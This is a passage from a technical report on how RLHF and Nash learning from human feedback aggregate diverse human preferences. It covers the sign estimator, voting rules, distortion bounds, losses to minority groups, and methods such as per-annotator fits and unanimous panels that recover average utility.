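Only one of the five cases reverses the order. With two peaks of equal size, the majority still prefers the option with the higher average utility, though the fitted gap almost vanishes. Heavy tails also preserve the order when they balance. The fitted gap is nearly correct in this case because the extreme 2% cancel out and everyone else has a gap of exactly 1. The normal formula gives 0.37 for the same standard deviation. If the tails are so heavy that the average doesn't exist, as with the Cauchy distribution, the majority preference still follows the centre of the population, but there is no average utility to recover.

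Skew makes the reward model rank two options in the wrong order when the few people with strong preferences favor the option with higher average utility. The Pell Grant example is almost exactly this case. When those people favor the other option, the majority's choice does have higher average utility, but the reward model overstates its advantage.

### The sign estimator

If the majority is right about every pair, a developer can aim to reproduce majorities instead of shares. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues does this by replacing the logistic loss with

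L(r) = −E[(2Y − 1)·sign(r(y) − r(y′))]

where Y is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 if they chose y′. Each choice adds −1 if the chosen response has the higher score and +1 if it has the lower. The size of the score gap has no effect, so a choice that contradicts the model by a wide margin costs no more than one that contradicts it narrowly.

For a pair with a 60% majority, a ranking that matches the majority has an average loss of −0.2, compared with +0.2 for one that doesn't. Under symmetry, ranking responses by average utility matches the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can have a lower loss. If the reward model is flexible enough to represent average utility, it must order almost all the compared pairs by average utility to reach the minimum loss.

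In the earlier example, where A beats B and C 60% of the time each and B beats C 90% of the time, the sign estimator correctly ranks A first, whereas the standard fit ranks B first. The sign estimator also corrects the ranking in the example where an obvious slip made B easier to compare with A.

In general, this guarantee covers only the order. For linear utilities it also covers the sizes of the gaps, up to a common factor, because the order of enough pairs determines the relative weights of the features. This requires pairs whose features differ only slightly, in every direction. Such pairs show where one response stops being better than the other, whereas many different weights would give the same order for a lopsided pair.

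The sign estimator needs more data than ordinary fits. Its error in the direction of average tastes shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logistic fit. The informative pairs are those where people's choices are nearly even, and each of these choices reveals little. Earlier methods that tried to estimate the whole distribution of tastes converge more slowly as the number of features d grows, with error shrinking roughly like n^(−1/d). With 20 features, halving the error at that rate would take about a million times as much data.

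### Maximum score estimation

The econometrician Charles Manski proposed essentially the same idea in 1975 as maximum score estimation. He chose the weights that correctly predicted the most choices, and assumed only that the unexplained part of each choice had a median of zero, whatever the features. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard derived the cube-root rate in 1990. In mixed logit, the unexplained part combines choice noise with a person's unusual tastes, and symmetry gives that combination a median of zero. Without symmetry, the method targets median preferences, and a developer who wants the average has no reason to expect the two to agree.

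The number of correct predictions is hard to optimise because a small change in the scores usually leaves it the same, so the gradient is usually zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace sign(t) with the smooth curve 2σ(λt) − 1, which they make steeper during training by raising λ from 1 to 15. A convex loss, such as the logistic or hinge loss, would be easier to minimise, but they warn that it would essentially bring back the standard fit.

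*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes the same smooth loss in terms of voting. If every response has its own free score, minimising the number of contradicted choices is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. It follows all the majorities if they are consistent, and otherwise tends to overrule the narrow ones.

### When the sign estimator is worse

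When preferences are skewed, switching to the sign estimator can replace a correct ranking with a wrong one. Suppose A is worth 1 to 70% of people and −4 to the rest, B is worth 0 to everyone, and C is worth −2 to everyone. Their average utilities are −0.5, 0 and −2, so B is best. With logistic noise, A beats B in 51.7% of comparisons, A beats C in 70.3%, and B beats C in 88.1%.

The sign estimator follows the majorities and ranks A first. The standard fit counts all the wins and correctly ranks B first, because B wins 68% of its comparisons on average and A wins 61%. The minority's strong dislike of A shows up in the comparisons with C, which A wins less often than B does, but the sign estimator ignores that difference once A has a majority.

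### The test on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues also tried the sign estimator on the 200 simulated personas described earlier. With 200,000 choices, it cut the error from the standard fit's 63° to about 41°, and the disagreement with the true average from 12% to 8%. With the more varied personas, the error fell from 74° to 50° and the disagreement from 18% to 11%.

An angle of 41° is still large. It would put 23% of pairs in the wrong order if responses differed equally in all directions. Only 8% are actually in the wrong order, which suggests that much of the error is in combinations of features that seldom differ between these responses. A policy that learns to write unusual responses could be affected by that error more often.

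The researchers also tried a method that uses records of who made each choice to sort annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each group and averages the results. With two groups, the method did better than the standard fit, but it got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat all of these versions without using those records.

Aouad and colleagues take the test as evidence that the method is robust, because nothing in it forced the personas' tastes to be symmetric. But it is evidence only about the amount of skew these personas had. GPT-4o-mini supplied their preferences, and two personas differed on average by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to choose a given response, compared with about 30 points for two people drawn at random from the 70/30 population. A language model may also have too little information about unusual people to reproduce the rare,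 strong preferences that cause the damage.

The simulation also favours both methods because the personas, besides sharing one noise function, had utilities that were linear in the same features the fitted models used. Language models given part of a person's survey predicted that person's other survey answers with about 88% accuracy, but nobody asked the 200 people which chatbot responses they preferred. A test on real people would need an independent measure of their average utility, which is hard to obtain.

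### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many projects take majority votes before fitting, which makes the scores follow the Copeland rule, as Halpern and colleagues note. After a vote, every share is 0 or 1, so the right side of line 6 in the derivation from shares to scores becomes the number of majority contests that a response wins, and the scores rank responses by that number. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

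If people's utility gaps are distributed symmetrically for every pair of responses, the response with the highest average utility wins all its contests, the second-highest loses only one, and so on. The Copeland order then matches the order of average utility. Using majority labels is therefore a second way to exploit symmetry without changing the training loss.

Majority labels don't record the size of the gaps between responses' average utilities. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the logistic loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so the scores stay finite only if training penalizes large scores or stops early. With such a penalty, three responses that win two, one and no comparisons get evenly spaced scores, whether their average utilities are 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0.

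The panel's vote also has to match the population's majority. If 55% of people prefer a response, the majority of a five-person panel votes for it only 59% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel about 84%. With small panels, the expected label still lies between the true share and 1, so the fit falls between the Borda and Copeland rules.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often follows the Copeland rule already. Developers usually collect just one label per pair, so each recorded share is already 0 or 1, and taking a majority vote would change nothing. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the known faults of the Borda rule. But a single label records one annotator's choice, which may differ from the majority's. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, two independent annotators, one for each pair, will both choose A only 36%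 of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar pairs, and their labels average out to something close to the population's shares, which brings back the Borda rule, at least approximately.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the reward is linear in fixed features, any rule that considers only which response the majority prefers in each pair can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. The paper proposes a version of the Copeland rule that first excludes rankings with this fault.

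An and colleagues propose a smooth loss, Soft Copeland, intended to produce the same rule in ordinary training. The name is misleading because the loss weights each pair by the size of its majority, which the Copeland rule does not use. As the smoothing disappears, the loss becomes the same count of contradicted choices as the sign estimator's loss, so it approaches Kemeny's rule.

### Looking for skew

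Skew is most likely where a response matters a lot to a few people and slightly to everyone else, as with advice about a rare illness. Economists have long allowed for skew. Mixed logit studies often give price a log-normal coefficient, because nobody prefers to pay more but some people mind much more than others. Dislike of factual errors or of long answers might follow a similar pattern. The large survey of values described earlier didn't find two opposed camps, but it measured positions on a scale of values rather than utility gaps, so it can't show whether the people far from the middle care more.

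A single share can't identify the shape of a population, since many shapes produce the same share. Several shares together can rule out symmetry. If gaps were symmetric for every pair and people shared a noise function, majorities would always follow average utility and could never form a cycle. A cycle too strong to be explained by sampling error therefore means that one of these conditions has failed. The absence of cycles is weak evidence of symmetry, because the 70/30 population produces none with only two responses.

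Developers can also compare a weak and a strong version of the same difference. If 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose 4, 51.7% choose it. If they gain only 0.4 or lose 1.6 from a milder version, 46.9% choose it. The majority changes even though each person's preference points the same way. This can't happen if preferences are symmetrically distributed, because the majority then follows the sign of the average, which stays the same when every gap is multiplied by the same positive number. About 1,100 choices would put the lower share two standard errors below one half, and about 3,400 would put the higher share two standard errors above it. In practice, it is difficult to write two versions that change the stakes in the same proportion for everybody. One approach is to mention a contested subject once in one response and several times in another.

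Ratings allow a more direct check. If the same people rate both responses in a pair, a developer can take the difference between each person's two ratings and see whether the mean and median differences have opposite signs. The standard measure of skewness is 0 for a symmetric population and −0.87 for the 70/30 population. If rating errors supply half of the total variance, the measured value shrinks to about −0.31, and it takes around 250 people to distinguish this from zero. Rating scales also have a lowest score. If someone who would lose 10 from a response already gives it that score, someone who would lose 100 can't rate it any lower, so the ratings understate the extreme losses that pull the mean furthest from the median.

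## How much average utility is lost

If a reward model misorders two responses of nearly equal value, the policy loses little average utility. A developer therefore needs to know how much average utility the trained policy loses to judge how serious an error in the reward model is. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with distortion, a concept from voting theory. They divide the average utility of the best policy by that of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method may produce a policy with only half the achievable average utility.

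The paper's setting has one prompt and a finite list of responses. Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and people can differ in any way within that range. Person i chooses y over y′ with probability σ(γ·(u_i(y) − u_i(y′))), where the decisiveness γ is the same for everyone. (The paper calls this β, but this report uses β for the strength of policy training.) The annotators are a random sample of the target population, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give any response any score. The setting therefore assumes a representative panel, a shared noise function and order-preserving noise, but not identical utility, independent deviations or normality.

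### A limit on every method

If each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2)·(1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

The proof uses the kind of population described under the first assumption, in which every pair of responses splits 50–50. A fraction q of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at a small amount ε. The pairs split evenly when

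q·(σ(γ) − ½) = (1 − q)·(σ(γε) − ½)

The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so σ(γε) − ½ is about γε/4. The special response has average utility q, and each of the others has (1 − q)ε. Dividing q by (1 − q)ε gives (γ/4)/(σ(γ) − ½), which matches the formula above. As before, a method can find the special response only by luck.

The table gives the limit for several values of γ. The last column is an upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF when the policy can move any distance from the reference policy.

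| Decisiveness γ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people choose more decisively, because noisy choices carry information about how much people care. Gölz and colleagues suggest that someone might pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That corresponds to γ ≈ 4.6 and a limit of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

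### The bounds for RLHF

Without a limit on distance, RLHF always produces the response with the highest Borda score. Borda scores compare this response and the best response with the pool rather than with each other, and the curvature of σ can cause an error in each comparison. RLHF's upper bound is therefore the square of the limit for all methods. The true worst case is between the last two columns of the table. For large γ, it is at least about γ, which is twice the limit for all methods.

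Losses can be much larger when the policy has to stay near a reference policy. Suppose γ is 5 and there are three responses, A, B and C. For 3% of people, B is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. For the other 97%, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. The average utilities of A, B and C are 0.194, 0.03 and 0.97.

Suppose C appears in the data 200 times as often as A or B, so almost every comparison involving A or B is against C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, because a few people like B much more than C, while most people like A only slightly more than B. The reward model therefore scores B above A. This does no harm if the policy can write C, which has the highest score. But if the reference policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C, the trained policy can't write C either. If the limit on its distance from the reference policy is loose enough,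 the trained policy writes only B and gets an average utility of 0.03. Writing only A would have given 0.194, so the distortion is 6.5.

The loss grows exponentially with γ in examples like this. The distortion is about 500 when γ = 10, the minority is 0.02% of people, A has a utility of 0.1 for everyone else, and C is common enough in the data.

Gölz and colleagues also find that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, whatever the value of γ, when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They see this as a risk for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

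### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy by comparing responses instead of scoring each one. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the developer first fits a model that predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The policy is then trained in a game against a rival policy, where each produces a response and does better the more likely people are to prefer it to the other's. The goal is to find the policy that does best against its strongest possible rival. Since both players can choose from the same policies, such a policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival.

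If one response beats every other in majority votes, NLHF without a penalty writes only that response. If majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. RLHF without a penalty writes only B, which has the highest Borda score, although most people prefer A to it. NLHF writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. Against this mixture, each of the three responses wins half the time. Voting theorists call the mixture a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for open-ended text, developers can only approximate the solution, by training a policy against earlier versions of itself.

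Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the lower limit for all methods, so no method can have a better worst case. The proof rests on one inequality. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(γ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (γ/4)·u − (σ(γ) − ½)·v

Averaged over people and responses, the NLHF policy's win rate against the best policy is at least one half. The average utility of the best policy is therefore at most (γ/4)/(σ(γ) − ½) times that of the NLHF policy. This holds for any reference policy, any limit on distance from it and any choice of which pairs to compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

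NLHF can still choose the worse response. In the population where 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose 4, the response has an average utility of 0.7 and its alternative has 1.2, once each person's utilities are shifted so that their less preferred option is worth 0. Since 51.7% of choices favour the response, NLHF and RLHF both produce a policy that always gives that response if nothing limits them. The distortion is 1.71, below the guaranteed maximum of 2.07 when the largest utility gap is 4.

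### When the data match the reference policy

The exponential example requires a response that dominates the data but that the reference policy almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer keeps the scores within a fixed range.

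The bound depends on B, a cap on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. In what the paper calls a representative regime for the strength of the drift penalty, distortion grows in proportion to γ·B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the data and the reference policy match, distortion is at most a constant times γ, which is the best possible rate. RLHF may still have a larger constant than NLHF.

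The example with three responses shows why a match helps. If the reference policy wrote each response as often as it appears in the data, it would write C about 99% of the time. C has the highest score and the highest average utility, so ranking A and B in the wrong order would hardly matter.

Whether the comparison data match the reference policy depends on which model wrote the responses. In the standard procedure described by Xiao and colleagues, a model first trained on demonstrations writes both responses in each pair. That model is usually also the reference policy, in which case B is zero. B may not be zero if a developer reuses public comparisons of other models' answers.

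The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme", but the mismatch can easily be extreme for long texts. Suppose another model wrote a 300-token response and gave each token 1.2 times the probability that the reference policy does. The two probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of 1.2³⁰⁰, so B is at least 55 and the bound is too loose to be useful. The bound may also be too pessimistic, because it treats two wordings of the same answer as unrelated responses.

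### What the worst case leaves out

A distortion of 2.53 means losing 60% of achievable utility in the worst case, and a typical population may lose less. In the population used to prove the lower limit, every comparison is equally likely to go either way, whereas real data usually contain clear majorities. The inequality in the NLHF proof gives a tighter limit for pairs with a clear majority. With γ = 5, if 73% of choices favour one response over another, the average utility of the losing response is at most 1.73 times that of the winner. If 90% favour it, the limit falls to 1.40 times.

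Agreement within a population also reduces the possible loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares the average utility of the best single policy with what people would get if each received their own favourite response. Suppose these are 0.75 and 0.80, with γ = 5. A policy that wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, as the NLHF policy does, then falls short of the best single policy by at most 1.53 times the 0.05 difference. Its average utility is therefore at least 0.67, and the best policy's is at most 1.11 times as high. The paper's theorem doesn't cover RLHF.

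The ratio also depends on where utility is zero. In the 70/30 population, the averages of 0.7 and 1.2 give a ratio of 1.71. If both responses also answered the user's question, adding 4 to everybody's utility, the averages would be 4.7 and 5.2 and the ratio only 1.11, though the policy would still lose 0.5 per person. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so a developer can't calculate the ratio from preference data alone. The difference in average utility is often more informative because it doesn't depend on the zero point.

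But real losses can exceed these bounds when the assumptions about noise fail. Suppose a flattering response is worth 0 to everyone and an honest one is worth 0.1. With γ = 5, the honest response leads by 0.5 in units of choice noise, but raters with a bias of 1 towards flattery, in the same units, mostly choose the flattering one. Without limits, RLHF and NLHF would both produce only the flattering response, and the distortion would be infinite.

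### When the model scores down what everyone prefers

The bounds assume that the reward model can score each response independently of the others. A real reward model calculates scores from features that responses share, so it can score a response below one that everyone likes less, which violates Pareto optimality (also called unanimity).

In this example, everyone's utility and the reward model are linear in two features, accuracy and politeness. Half the population values a unit of accuracy at 9 and a unit of politeness at 2. The other half values them at 1 and 0. Nearly all the pairs in the data differ by one unit of one feature. The more accurate response wins ½·σ(9) + ½·σ(1) ≈ 86.5% of the time, and the more polite one ½·σ(2) + ½·σ(0) ≈ 69.0%. The fitted reward model therefore gives accuracy a weight of 1.86 and politeness a weight of 0.80.

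Everyone prefers a response with one more unit of accuracy to one with four more units of politeness: the first half of the population by 9 − 8 = 1, and the second half by 1 − 0 = 1. But the reward model scores the polite response higher, by 4·0.80 − 1.86 ≈ 1.35. The logistic curve is almost flat between 5 and 9, so valuing accuracy at 9 instead of 5 barely changes the fit. As a result, the fit underrates accuracy much more than politeness.

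Halpern and colleagues prove that such failures exist for linear reward models and a wide family of losses, including the logistic loss, even if the developer knows every annotator's preference on every pair. They explain that the fit must use one set of weights for all comparisons, so comparisons that are numerous or involve large feature differences can outweigh one on which annotators are unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. The theorem shows that failures are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur. Developers who train the whole network also give the reward model more freedom than a linear model has.

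Richer features reduce this problem but can't remove every error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, its logistic loss above the lowest possible, into two parts. One part comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as majorities that form a cycle, and it can grow with richer features, which reveal more of these preferences.

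In experiments on three preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest total. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains this, since a model with richer features can always ignore the extra ones. The study measures how well scores predict choices, so it doesn't show how much average utility people lose.

### Losses on real preferences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used people's actual choices in four areas to estimate the loss in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They fitted a separate linear utility function to each person and considered a system that repeatedly chooses between two options. They measured how much utility people gain over a coin toss, and reported how much of the best possible average gain the system loses.

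The published figures are for a random dictatorship, which settles each question the way a randomly chosen person would. They do not measure the loss from RLHF directly.

| Choices | Share of the best possible gain lost |
|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Language model responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% |

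RLHF provably produces the same average results as a random dictatorship under five conditions. Utilities must be linear in the model's features, and the system must get the same mix of questions as the annotators did. The annotators must choose without noise and each contribute the same share of labels to every question. The system must also choose each option with the probability that the fitted scores predict. In policy training, this means β = 1 and a reference policy that generates both options equally often.

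The last condition accounts for much of the loss. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two options, 20% prefer the second, and all care equally. The best system always chooses the first. A random dictatorship chooses it 80% of the time and loses 40% of the possible gain, even though the option it favours is the better one on average. Training with a larger β would recover most of that loss, but would increase the loss in the 70/30 population, where the majority favours the worse option. The 26.0% figure for language model responses therefore does not estimate the loss from a strongly optimised policy.

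In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the possible gain if a few people have very strong preferences and most others weakly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that this pattern does not generally arise in their four datasets. But their method could hardly have detected it, because they inferred the strength of each person's preferences from how consistently that person chose, and penalised large estimates. Losses of 10 and 100 would therefore get similar estimates. The individual models were also imperfect, and for language model responses they predicted 74.5% of the choices held back for testing.

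### Losses to particular groups

Average utility may not show who bears the loss. In the 70/30 population, both RLHF and NLHF give the majority the highest utility it could have and the minority zero, when each minority member could have had a utility of 4. The distortion is 1.71 for the whole population, 1 for the majority and infinite for the minority.

Maximising true average utility may also sacrifice one group for another. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that RLHF, a random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest average utility would each leave some Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum utility removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average.

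Brodkey and colleagues measured group losses using people's ratings of four coffees at a public tasting. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison for each person in the training data, and tested the resulting policies on other people's ratings. Each policy was a set of probabilities for serving each coffee, and could move only a limited distance from serving all four equally often. The six overlapping groups included the whole sample and groups defined by traits such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. For each group, the researchers divided the average rating under that group's best fixed policy by the average under the trained policy.

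In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the ratio for whichever group did worst, averaged over repeated runs.

| Policy | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, the same for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Trained to depend on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

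In the coffee study, NLHF raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group would have done better with no training. In the second study, the untrained policy gave one of two factually wrong explanations a third of the time, and training helped every policy avoid them. Training shared across groups is therefore most likely to hurt a group when preferences among the options reflect taste rather than quality.

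The method in the last row learns a separate policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. In theory, it gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against that group's own best policy. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

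The measured ratios are far below the theoretical maximum. In the main tests, people always chose the option they had rated higher, so no finite bound applies. When the researchers added noise to the choices with γ = 4, the worst group's ratio in the coffee study was 1.27 for NLHF and 1.09 for the policy that depends on groups, whose theoretical maximum is 2.07. The researchers didn't test RLHF, and four coffees leave little room for the rare, intense preferences that cause the largest losses.

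## Ways to repair the estimate

The limits on distortion in the previous section apply to methods that use one anonymous comparison per person, and Nash learning already does as well as any such method can. To do better, a developer has to collect more information than this. Each kind of extra information relaxes only some of the five assumptions, so which kind to collect depends on which assumption has failed.

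### Recording who answered

The simplest change is to store an ID with each choice so that the developer can group choices by person. The developer can then fit a utility function to each person's choices and average the results, instead of fitting one function to the pooled choices. In the population where 70% gain 1 from a response and 30% lose 4, the separate fits give +1 and −4, and their average across the population is −0.5, which is correct. The pooled fit gives +0.07.

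Fitting each person's utility separately avoids the assumptions of identical utility, independent deviations and normality. It still requires a shared noise function to put everyone's utilities in the same units.

Few annotators make enough choices to train a reward model on their data alone. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by learning one set of features from everyone's choices and estimating only a short list of weights for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on the same idea and cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights once the shared features have been learned.

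Ten comparisons reveal much less about the strongest preferences. Someone with a utility gap of 4 gives the same answer ten times in a row 83% of the time, and someone with a gap of 10 almost always does. Comparing responses that differ a tenth as much is more informative, because the gaps shrink to 0.4 and 1, and the two people choose their preferred response 60% and 73% of the time. This works only if the utility gap shrinks in proportion to the difference in features.

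### Asking the same person twice

Suppose half of one population gains 4 from a response and the other half loses 4, while everyone in a second population is indifferent. Both populations split 50–50 when each person answers once. If each person answers twice, people in the divided population repeat their first answer 96% of the time, and people in the indifferent one only 50% of the time.

Average utility is zero in both populations, so a developer who cares only about the average could ignore the difference between them for this pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that the difference matters for any objective that ranks broad approval above sharp division. Knowing how divided a population is also helps estimate the average on other pairs, because the amount of division determines how much the pooled fit shrinks a gap.

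A "no preference" button would provide some of the same information without a second question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether recorded disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from answers that a forced choice hides, or from both. Distributional preference learning can also flag divisive responses, but it can't separate lasting differences from ordinary noise.

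Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, make the stronger assumptions that utility is linear in a response's features and that the developer can find pairs of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. They prove that two comparisons per person then determine the entire distribution of tastes in the population, and that one comparison per person determines the average if people choose without noise.

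The result for one comparison seems to contradict the proofs that such data can't reveal average utility. The explanation is that Ge and colleagues give everyone's list of tastes θ a length of 1. Let q be the difference in features between two responses. For one person, add up q over all the directions in which that person prefers the first response. The sideways parts cancel by symmetry, so the result points along θ, and its length is the same for everyone. Averaging over people gives

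average θ = (1/c)·E[share choosing the first response × q]

where the expectation runs over all directions and c depends only on the number of features. With two features, c is 1/π.

Setting every length to 1 means that nobody can care more than anybody else overall. With a single feature, the tastes +1 and −4 in the 70/30 population become +1 and −1, and the average is +0.4 instead of −0.5. More features help, because people reveal how much they dislike something by what they give up to avoid it. Suppose everyone also values accuracy at 3. The tastes (1, 3) and (−4, 3) then become (0.32, 0.95) and (−0.80, 0.60). The average for the contested feature is now −0.02, which has the right sign, but its size relative to accuracy is only 13% of the true value.

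Ge and colleagues also prove that one graded answer per person can replace the two comparisons. Each annotator reports whether the first response is better by more than a fixed margin, and almost any margin works. But everyone has to apply the same margin, and people use words such as "much better" differently.

### Averaging over user types

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* studies how to train one policy for several types of people, each with its own reward function. It proves that only a weighted sum of the types' rewards ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits people's choices. Choices never determine the zero point of a type's rewards, but adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses. Giving each person equal weight makes the sum equal to average utility.

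Unlike the Borda order, the average also doesn't depend on which responses annotators compared. Based on rewards estimated for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could change the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

The paper concentrates on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on recorded choices without fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula and so has the same trouble with mixed populations. A partial correction needs only pairs of labels from the same user. If Δ is the average gap and V is the variance of people's gaps, the share choosing the first response is approximately

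p ≈ σ(Δ) + ½·σ″(Δ)·V

Standard training keeps only the first term. V, the variance of utility gaps across people, can't be estimated from anonymous labels, but paired labels can be used to measure how much people's choice probabilities vary. Dividing the variance of those probabilities by σ′(Δ)² gives V.

In the earlier worked case with deviations of ±1, the pooled fit estimated an average gap of 1 as 0.71. The correction raises this estimate to 1.14, which halves the error. In the 70/30 population, it moves the score from +0.07 to +0.12, further from the true −0.5. The correction can undo shrinkage when people's gaps are roughly symmetric, but it does not account for skew.

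In another test, with three equally common simulated types, ordinary DPO favoured the middle type's preferred responses, although average reward was highest near the other two types' favourites. Corrected DPO favoured the responses with the highest average reward, and a correction stronger than the theory recommends came even closer to the best policy.

### Why only unanimous panels count

A method that finds the exact average needs much more information. For every pair of responses, the developer collects a label from one person of each type. Let g_u be the utility gap for type u. Under Bradley-Terry, each type's odds of choosing the first response are exp(g_u), and multiplying them gives

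P(all choose the first) / P(all choose the second) = exp(Σ g_u)

The log-odds among unanimous panels are therefore the sum of the gaps, so dividing them by the number of types gives the average gap exactly. The paper's consistent loss uses this result by training DPO only on unanimous panels, with the predicted log-odds multiplied by the number of types.

The probability that a panel splits in a particular way depends on the average and on which types have large gaps. A loss that depends only on the policy, which represents the average, cannot account for how the gaps differ between types. The paper proves that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind discards all split panels.

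Keeping only unanimous panels can discard nearly all the data. If seven members of each ten-person panel gain 1 from a response and three lose 4, only about one panel in 10,300 is unanimous. Of those unanimous panels, 99.3% reject the response, which gives log-odds of −5. Dividing by ten gives the correct average utility of −0.5. The developer must pay for about 100,000 labels to get each unanimous panel.

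The panel also has to contain people in the right proportions. With one member from each side, the method would return (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Whoever defines the types and decides how many seats each gets therefore sets the weights.

The researchers tested the loss by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on relabelled HH-RLHF data. Three simulated types preferred long, short and medium-length text. The table shows how often each method agreed with the true average reward about which of two responses was better.

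| Method | Anonymous labels, standard loss | Unanimous labels, consistent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The comparison does not account for the data lost when labels are discarded, because the researchers resampled each panel's choices until the panel agreed, so every pair eventually had a usable label. For practical use, the paper suggests fitting a reward model to each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data with that average before training the policy. This method uses all the labels and is still consistent, but it requires training and storing several models.

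### Best-of-three choices

Asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose that in one population all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In another, half the people rank A first, half rank it last, and each half splits evenly between B and C. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but 33% of people in the first pick A as the best of three, compared with 50% in the second.

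*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify such correlations but that, under its model of utility, best-of-three choices can. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary labels can mix different groups' preferences so that no later analysis can separate them.

Annotators need extra time to read a third response. The developer must also fit a model that allows correlation, since the standard formula can reverse the order when applied to larger sets, as it did with the Oppenheimer answers. Best-of-three choices don't measure how strongly people prefer a response without further assumptions. For example, the people who put A first in the second population above might gain 10 units of utility from it, or 0.1.

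### Response times

People usually decide faster when they care more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from one choice per anonymous person.

They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and wanders randomly, while also drifting at a speed v equal to that person's utility gap. The person chooses the first response when the leaning reaches b and the second when it reaches −b. A high boundary b describes a cautious person who waits for more evidence. The model gives

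P(first response) = σ(2bv), average decision time = (b/v)·tanh(bv)

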